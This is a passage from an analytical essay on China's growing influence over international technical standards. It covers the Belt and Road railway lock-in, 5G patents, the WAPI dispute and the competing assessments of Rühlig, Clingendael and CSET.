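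The Star's *Indonesian professionals ready to operate Jakarta-Bandung HSR after knowledge transfer from China* (2025) reports that in October 2025, two years after the line opened, the operator said 513 Indonesians were ready to help operate and maintain it. This should reduce Indonesia's dependence on Chinese staff, though not necessarily on Chinese parts. The debt may be the bigger constraint, because Indonesia would still owe China the money even if it could buy compatible trains elsewhere. The debt has reached US$5.4 billion, or 75% of the project's cost, according to Indonesia at Melbourne. The Lowy Institute's *Concerns over China-backed high-speed railway do not derail Indonesia's agency* describes a dispute over the interest rate, with China asking for 3.4% and Indonesia insisting on 2%.

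Thailand provides more direct evidence of the link between loans and technology. According to the Lowy Institute's *Geopolitics Jakarta-Bandung high-speed railway*, China offered to lend 166 billion of the 179 billion baht needed for a railway there. The terms restricted Thailand to Chinese technology and required Chinese materials and workers. The Thai authorities refused, and the project reached a stalemate. The case supports Rühlig's account of how package deals work, but it shows that a borrower can turn one down.

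China also signs agreements with other governments to cooperate on standards. Rühlig counts 90 agreements with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. NUS's *China Standards and Digital Silk Road* (2022) gives a similar figure of 85 agreements with 49 countries and regions by June 2019. Fuchs counts only 44 with 36 states at the end of 2021, perhaps because he uses a narrower definition. Chinese experts admit that the agreements are vague, so Rühlig thinks that individual projects may matter more. In Turkmenistan, for example, the authorities registered 83 Chinese standards, which reportedly saved the China National Petroleum Corporation 15% of its investment in a gas field.

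Clingendael suggests that countries already using Chinese standards through these deals may be more willing to support them in votes at the formal international bodies. China is trying to make its railway standards international. It wants to lead this work in ISO and IEC, and Luo (2025) reports in *China seeks to expand global influence of its railway innovations* that a Chinese railway alliance announced a new committee for this purpose in July 2025. But success could weaken the lock-in, because foreign manufacturers have more reason to build compatible equipment if a Chinese specification becomes an ISO standard.

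### Would China have risen without the state?

A country with China's market and engineers would probably have gained influence under almost any government. Rühlig calls this growth in influence a natural reflection of China's innovativeness. In his report for the European Chamber, he argues that the state's systematic support gave Chinese participants an advantage and helped them gain influence.

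China's early failures suggest that state support alone wasn't enough. In 2006 the State Council already wanted to turn Chinese standards into international ones. But LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) notes that TD-SCDMA, a Chinese mobile standard, and WAPI, a Chinese alternative to Wi-Fi, were never widely adopted abroad. Rühlig attributes WAPI's international failure partly to China's refusal to disclose its security algorithm. China did much better with 5G, by which time its companies were technological leaders. State support had also grown by then, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

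For *Diffusion of Practice*, Fuchs and Eaton (2022) interviewed participants in a Chinese-German partnership on high-tech standards and found that even latecomers with competitive technology face formal and informal barriers. Fuchs explains that Chinese experts used the partnership to learn the rules, overcome language difficulties and become familiar with existing standards. The Germans hoped to keep China inside the established system and secure access to the Chinese market. In later work, Eaton describes how Chinese participants went from learning the basics to learning to lead, and have begun to spread their own practices abroad.

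This research raises a problem for the externalization argument. *Fighting fire with fire*, by Eaton and Fuchs, draws on the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's theory that countries do best internationally when their domestic institutions fit the international ones. A rising power therefore has good reason to change its own system. China's reform, with its new market tier, looks like an example. If so, China gained some of its influence by becoming less state-led, while it carried other parts of its state-centric system abroad.

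The state's effect on China's influence in 5G can't be isolated cleanly, because the state helped create both the companies and the early market. It most likely accelerated a rise in influence that was already coming and directed it towards the fields that industrial policy favoured. The state's role is much clearer in the BRI railways. It is hard to see how Chinese railway standards would have reached Indonesia, Ethiopia and Laos within a few years of each other without Chinese state banks and state-owned builders. China isn't alone in combining loans with technology, since Japan also offered financing with its bid for Jakarta–Bandung.

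## What power do standards give Beijing, and which fears are overstated?

In *Chinese influence through technical standardization power*, Rühlig argues that states can use standards to gain economic, legal, political and discursive influence. Discursive influence means shaping what people regard as normal. His earlier policy brief, *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards* (2021), explains how each kind works. The evidence is strongest for political influence, because some countries now depend on Chinese suppliers for their infrastructure. But Rühlig cites no case in which Beijing has used a standard to extract a political concession.

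### Economic power: royalties and adaptation costs

In his testimony, Rühlig cites an estimate that 55% of standards in information and communications technology involve patents, and the royalties can be large. He reports that Qualcomm earned €5.2 billion from licensing in 2017, more than a fifth of its revenue, though his 2021 brief gives the same figure for Ericsson. Nokia earned €1.65 billion, or 7% of its revenue. Companies whose proposals lose must also pay to redesign their products to fit the winning standard, on top of the royalties.

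China has mostly paid licence fees rather than collected them, and it was the world's second-largest payer over the 15 years before the testimony. Its large share of 5G patents should reduce those payments and bring in some income, but Rühlig's examples of companies with large royalty earnings are all Western. If Chinese patents are less technically relevant on average, as the IPlytics data suggest, China's third of the declared patents will probably earn less than a third of the royalties.

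The royalties would also go to Huawei and other companies, not directly to the party-state. Beijing has more direct power through its courts. China's Supreme Court has threatened companies with heavy penalties, through orders called anti-suit injunctions, if they take disputes over standard-essential patents to courts outside China. Rühlig sees this as an attempt to control what licences cost. The EU, with American support, took the matter to the WTO. This power probably depends more on how much foreign companies need to do business in China than on who wrote the standard.

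### Legal power: standards in trade law

Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country whose rules differ from an international standard may have to justify the difference, for example on grounds of health, safety or environmental protection. WTO agreements on services and government procurement also use international standards as benchmarks. A country that shapes an international standard can therefore influence which rules other countries can easily defend. Rühlig estimates that standards and related regulations affect around 80% of trade.

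Rühlig goes too far when he writes in the 2021 brief that failing to comply with the 5G standards China helped to shape would violate the agreement. In *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?*, a 2025 report for the Dutch think tank Clingendael, Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues point out that the agreement doesn't make standards legally binding. It encourages governments to base their technical regulations on them, and a government that thinks another's regulation is an unnecessary obstacle to trade has to bring a complaint. A company doesn't break WTO rules by ignoring a 5G standard, though it will struggle to sell phones.

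Rühlig gives no example of China using a standard it wrote to challenge another country's regulations, so for now this power is hypothetical. In the dispute over WAPI, China's alternative to Wi-Fi security, the United States used trade law against China.

### Political power: dependence on infrastructure

Rühlig describes two ways that lock-in could become political power. The supplier's government could demand concessions in return for parts and repairs, or the customer could avoid confrontation without being asked. The railways in Indonesia, Ethiopia and Laos are evidence of dependence, to varying degrees, but not of either political effect. A customer's self-restraint would be hard to detect, because governments rarely announce that they have held back out of caution.

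Beijing has used other kinds of dependence as leverage. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig (2026), in *China – A fragile power?*, cite its export controls on rare earths in 2025 and its restrictions in January 2026 on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. These cases make coercion through railways or telecoms networks more plausible, but China's leverage came from its control of the goods themselves. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig also describe how Chinese companies built much of Africa's telecoms infrastructure, often with cheap loans and training included. The networks then depend on Chinese companies for maintenance and upgrades, which gives Beijing leverage for years.

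Some other possible cases are more speculative. Rühlig thinks China's lead in digital port technology has probably spread its standards to foreign ports, but he knows of no comprehensive study. He also considers whether Chinese investors in European infrastructure might require Chinese standards, but he isn't aware of any such case.

### The disputed security risk

Rühlig treats security as part of the political power that standards give a country, but he doesn't settle how large the risk is. Some analysts argue that a technology's developers know its weaknesses best, so a country whose technology becomes an international standard could exploit those weaknesses worldwide. Others reply that engineers from rival countries examine a standard before it is adopted, which makes flaws hard to hide and may improve security.

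The US Department of Defense worried that American troops abroad might have to communicate over Chinese technology if the world built its 5G networks mainly on low frequencies. Chinese companies were strong in those frequencies, while American manufacturers had prioritised high ones, known as millimetre wave. Experts in China's defence industry have the same worry about foreign standards in Chinese communications.

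Rühlig says that deciding which parts of a technology to standardise affects security, whichever side is right about hidden flaws. He is also concerned that China openly combines civilian and military aims in its standards policy. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues give more weight to the developer's inside knowledge. Their example of this concern is the Western restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which they acknowledge are not directly related to standards. The fear is more convincing for equipment than for standards. Anyone can inspect a published specification, but a network operator may be unable to inspect all the software in a supplier's equipment or control its updates.

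### Discursive power: the case of WAPI

Standards can build values into technology. Rühlig's main example is WAPI, which China proposed as an international standard a few years after Wi-Fi was adopted. In his account, WAPI would have performed better than Wi-Fi but protected privacy less. By rejecting it, the standards bodies put privacy ahead of performance, whether they meant to or not, and people now expect roughly the level of privacy that Wi-Fi offers.

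Susann Lüdtke, an economist and one of the Clingendael authors, gives a different account of the WAPI dispute in StandICT.eu's *Geopolitics of ICT standardisation* (2024), a set of webinar slides. The Chinese government presented WAPI as a way to fix security weaknesses in Wi-Fi. It made the standard mandatory at home and licensed it to a limited number of Chinese companies, so foreign companies had to work with them to enter the market. The United States complained at the WTO, and the international bodies chose the Wi-Fi standard over WAPI in 2006. In her account, the dispute was mostly about market access and national security.

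Both versions are compatible with the claim that a technical choice can affect privacy. But WAPI is poor evidence that China can spread its values through standards, because the standard failed. Rühlig attributes the failure largely to procedural issues, so the standards bodies may not have been defending privacy at all.

He also reports that China rejected a standard for typing Cantonese on Western keyboards. The standard would hardly have weakened Mandarin, but the leadership worried about its symbolic importance, which suggests that Beijing takes the cultural effects of standards seriously. Chinese plans for facial recognition standards and the failed New IP proposal also raised fears about privacy. The smart city performance indicators that Chinese editors drafted in the ITU may be a better place to look for discursive power, since cities can use them, but researchers would still need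 to show that the indicators changed what cities did.

### Power without a threat

Rühlig's conclusions can sound contradictory. In the abstract of his 2023 article, he writes that the evidence "substantiates the widespread hypothesis" that China's growing role in standards empowers the party-state. The same year, he testified to the US commission that this growing role was neither surprising nor a threat.

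These two judgements are compatible, because a country can gain power without using it to harm others. Germany and the United States have had this kind of power for decades. But Rühlig argues that China's influence is not negative only as long as China is integrating into the existing standards bodies. Other countries can examine its proposals in those bodies and vote against them. A government that accepts Chinese standards as part of a railway loan has no such protection. That is why he calls the spread of de facto standards through the BRI "by far the most concerning development" for Europe and the United States.

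Rühlig's view that observers often overestimate China's unity seems to conflict with another passage in the testimony, where he describes China "swamping" standards bodies with proposals and delegates, backed by comprehensive coordination. Perhaps he means that coordination is strong in a few priority fields, such as 5G, and weaker elsewhere, which is roughly what he wrote in his 2021 brief.

Others have sometimes presented Rühlig's work in more dramatic terms. Wang reported in *China's 'state-centric approach' to technical standards-setting worries EU firms* that the European Chamber, which published Rühlig's 2021 report, called China's rise a "wake-up call" for Europe.

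### Where the rival accounts disagree

Ferreira Gomes and colleagues are more alarmed than Rühlig, even though their Clingendael report builds on his work. The report adopts his four kinds of power, renames discursive power "ideational" and adds technological power as a fifth. They warn that Europe could become a bystander in a system shaped by others.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. The Clingendael paper describes China Standards 2035 as a comprehensive strategy the government adopted through the National Standardisation Outline. Rühlig describes it as a research project, and his account is better supported because he can name the proposals the leadership left out. The Clingendael paper also says that China held the second-largest number of ISO secretariats in March 2025, with 90, but its own table gives the United States 92.

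Rühlig and the Clingendael paper agree that New IP failed but weigh the failure differently. Rühlig cites it as evidence that China doesn't dominate the ITU. The Clingendael paper calls the episode a wake-up call because it showed how well Chinese companies, research institutes and state-linked bodies could coordinate. Coordination is a reasonable concern, but it is an indirect measure of influence, and in this case it didn't produce a standard.

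In March 2026, Table.Media's *Standardization* reported that experts wanted Brussels to take China's strategy more seriously, and cited an incident in Oslo as a sign of Europe's vulnerability. Rühlig would hardly object to taking the strategy seriously, but *The tech standards that shape the future*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, is closer to his tone. It describes a field the West still largely dominates and advises Europeans to stay watchful.

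CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the greatest danger is overreaction. Its commentary appeared in ChinaFile's *Will China Set Global Tech Standards?* (2022), a debate that also included Rühlig. CSET considers 5G an exception, because Chinese companies had an unusual technical advantage and telecoms equipment has to be interoperable. In most other fields, it argues, countries and companies can opt out of a standard they dislike.

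This is a good reply to fears about ISO committees, where most standards are far less binding in practice than 5G standards. It works less well for the Belt and Road Initiative. Laos could have declined Chinese railway standards before construction, at the risk of losing the loan, but opting out now would mean replacing expensive equipment. Rühlig and CSET therefore differ more over how much weight to give infrastructure projects outside standards bodies than over how those bodies work.

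One study of internet standards found that Chinese companies are mostly free of government constraints. If that is right, a large number of contributions from Huawei is weak evidence of party-state power. Rühlig partly agrees, since he says state institutions help companies coordinate but don't set their priorities. The remaining disagreement is about how far a company's influence indicates the government's.

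Better counts wouldn't settle the whole debate, because some of it is about values. In the StandICT.eu slides, Daniel Fuchs describes international standardisation as an "exclusive club" in which richer countries have an outsized influence. He quotes a European standards official who thinks China, as the second-largest economy, is entitled to influence. People who accept this will see many of China's new secretariats as a fair correction, while those who think an authoritarian state should have little say over surveillance technology may oppose even a modest Chinese role in that field.

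### Would exclusion push China to build rival bodies?

Rühlig warns that China is likely to build rival standards bodies if the existing ones don't accommodate it. His 2021 brief considered four outcomes, based on whether countries cooperate or compete and whether they do so in shared or separate institutions. He thought competition within shared bodies would make them dysfunctional, and that cooperation between separate bodies would be difficult because each would try to have its standards apply everywhere. Of the two remaining outcomes, he favoured gradual adaptation of the existing bodies and considered competition between rival bodies the worst case.

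China's low use of international standards doesn't necessarily mean that it is drifting away from them. According to the 2021 brief, the share of new Chinese standards that came from international bodies fell from 54% in 2005 to 21% in 2017. This share may not be comparable with China's target of 85% by 2025, which Lüdtke describes as a "conversion rate of international standards". The target may instead measure the share of international standards that China adopts. If the international bodies published 1,000 standards, and China adopted 850 of them and wrote 3,150 of its own, it would meet the target, but only 21% of its new standards would come from abroad.

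These numbers are invented, but China does write many standards. SESEC (2026) counts more than 50,000 national standards and more than 120,000 association standards. The share of Chinese standards that come from abroad fell while China was gaining posts in ISO and IEC, so exclusion from those bodies is unlikely to explain the fall.

Rühlig's interpretation of the decline has softened. In 2021 he took it as a sign that China joined international bodies out of a "craving for power". By 2023 he was also considering whether it came from standards officials protecting their jobs. He noted the European Chamber's observation that adoption had risen slightly since 2017, though some of the adopted standards differed from the international versions.

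The clearest example of a new Chinese-led organisation is the WLAN Application Alliance, an industry group for wireless networks founded in Shenzhen in September 2022. Rühlig links it to the Outline's plan for consortia in China that would work in English, attract foreign companies and compete with mostly American consortia such as the IETF. He had heard rumours of at least five more such groups. China was gaining influence in the established bodies when the alliance began, so ambition is at least as good an explanation for it as exclusion from those bodies. The United States has long hosted similar consortia, and few people regard them as an attack on ISO.

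Europe has restricted Chinese influence in ETSI, its telecoms standards body, where companies vote directly. Before the reform, confidential analyses found that the 20 largest participants, many of them Chinese, held a large share of the votes. Huawei also led the cybersecurity committee until recently. The EU changed the rules so that only national standards bodies vote on standards that support European legislation. Most of the criticism came from American companies, which also lost votes. The change covers less than 5% of ETSI's work, too little to show how China would respond to being shut out.

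Later evidence is mixed. In slides from September 2024, Fuchs says the idea of a BRI Regional Standards Forum has been put on hold, and notes that an official BRI plan from November 2023 emphasised cooperation with international standards bodies. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues think China wants to reshape the existing system from within. But *Practice diffusion* argues that China is mastering the established bodies while spreading its own practices abroad to lay the foundations of "a China-centric standardization regime". If so, China could build an alternative system through training and infrastructure projects without leaving ISO.

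Rühlig's warning is plausible, since exclusion would remove one reason for China to stay. But these cases don't show that exclusion causes rival bodies to form, and they suggest that such bodies may form even when China is included.

### Rühlig's advice and his latest views

In 2021 Rühlig wanted Europe to keep standard-setting as non-political as possible, let China gain influence, insist that everyone follow the existing rules, and spend more on research. By 2023 he thought governments would have to do more, but that the more they intervened, the more their system would resemble China's.

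His testimony recommends continued but conditional cooperation with China and closer coordination between Europe and the United States. To counter lock-in, he says, they should tie their infrastructure finance abroad to international standards. He suggests creating a register, possibly within NATO, of standards projects that affect security, and sending more government representatives to standards bodies. He also proposes funding civil society groups, which have no products to sell and can speak more freely about human rights.

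CSET prefers a narrower response of helping American companies take part in standards-setting and removing export-control rules that keep some of them out of meetings with blacklisted Chinese companies. It cites a US government study in which only a small minority of private-sector respondents were concerned about Chinese participation. These companies know the committees well, but Rühlig points out that national security isn't their main concern.

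His latest work is much tougher on Beijing. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig argue that slower growth is making China rely more on coercion and less on the appeal of its market. They want the EU to use its leverage too, for example by attaching conditions to market access. They would also make it easier to activate the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's strongest trade defence tool, by requiring a qualified majority of member states to block its use rather than to approve it.

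This is very different from the non-political approach of 2021. But the 2026 paper covers Europe's whole economic policy towards China, and standards are a small part of it. Its account of how standards create lock-in is largely unchanged. Rühlig seems to have changed his mind more about how to deal with Beijing than about what standards can do. He and Garcia-Herrero still don't regard lock-in as inevitable, and expect it to depend partly on whether Europe offers developing countries a credible alternative.
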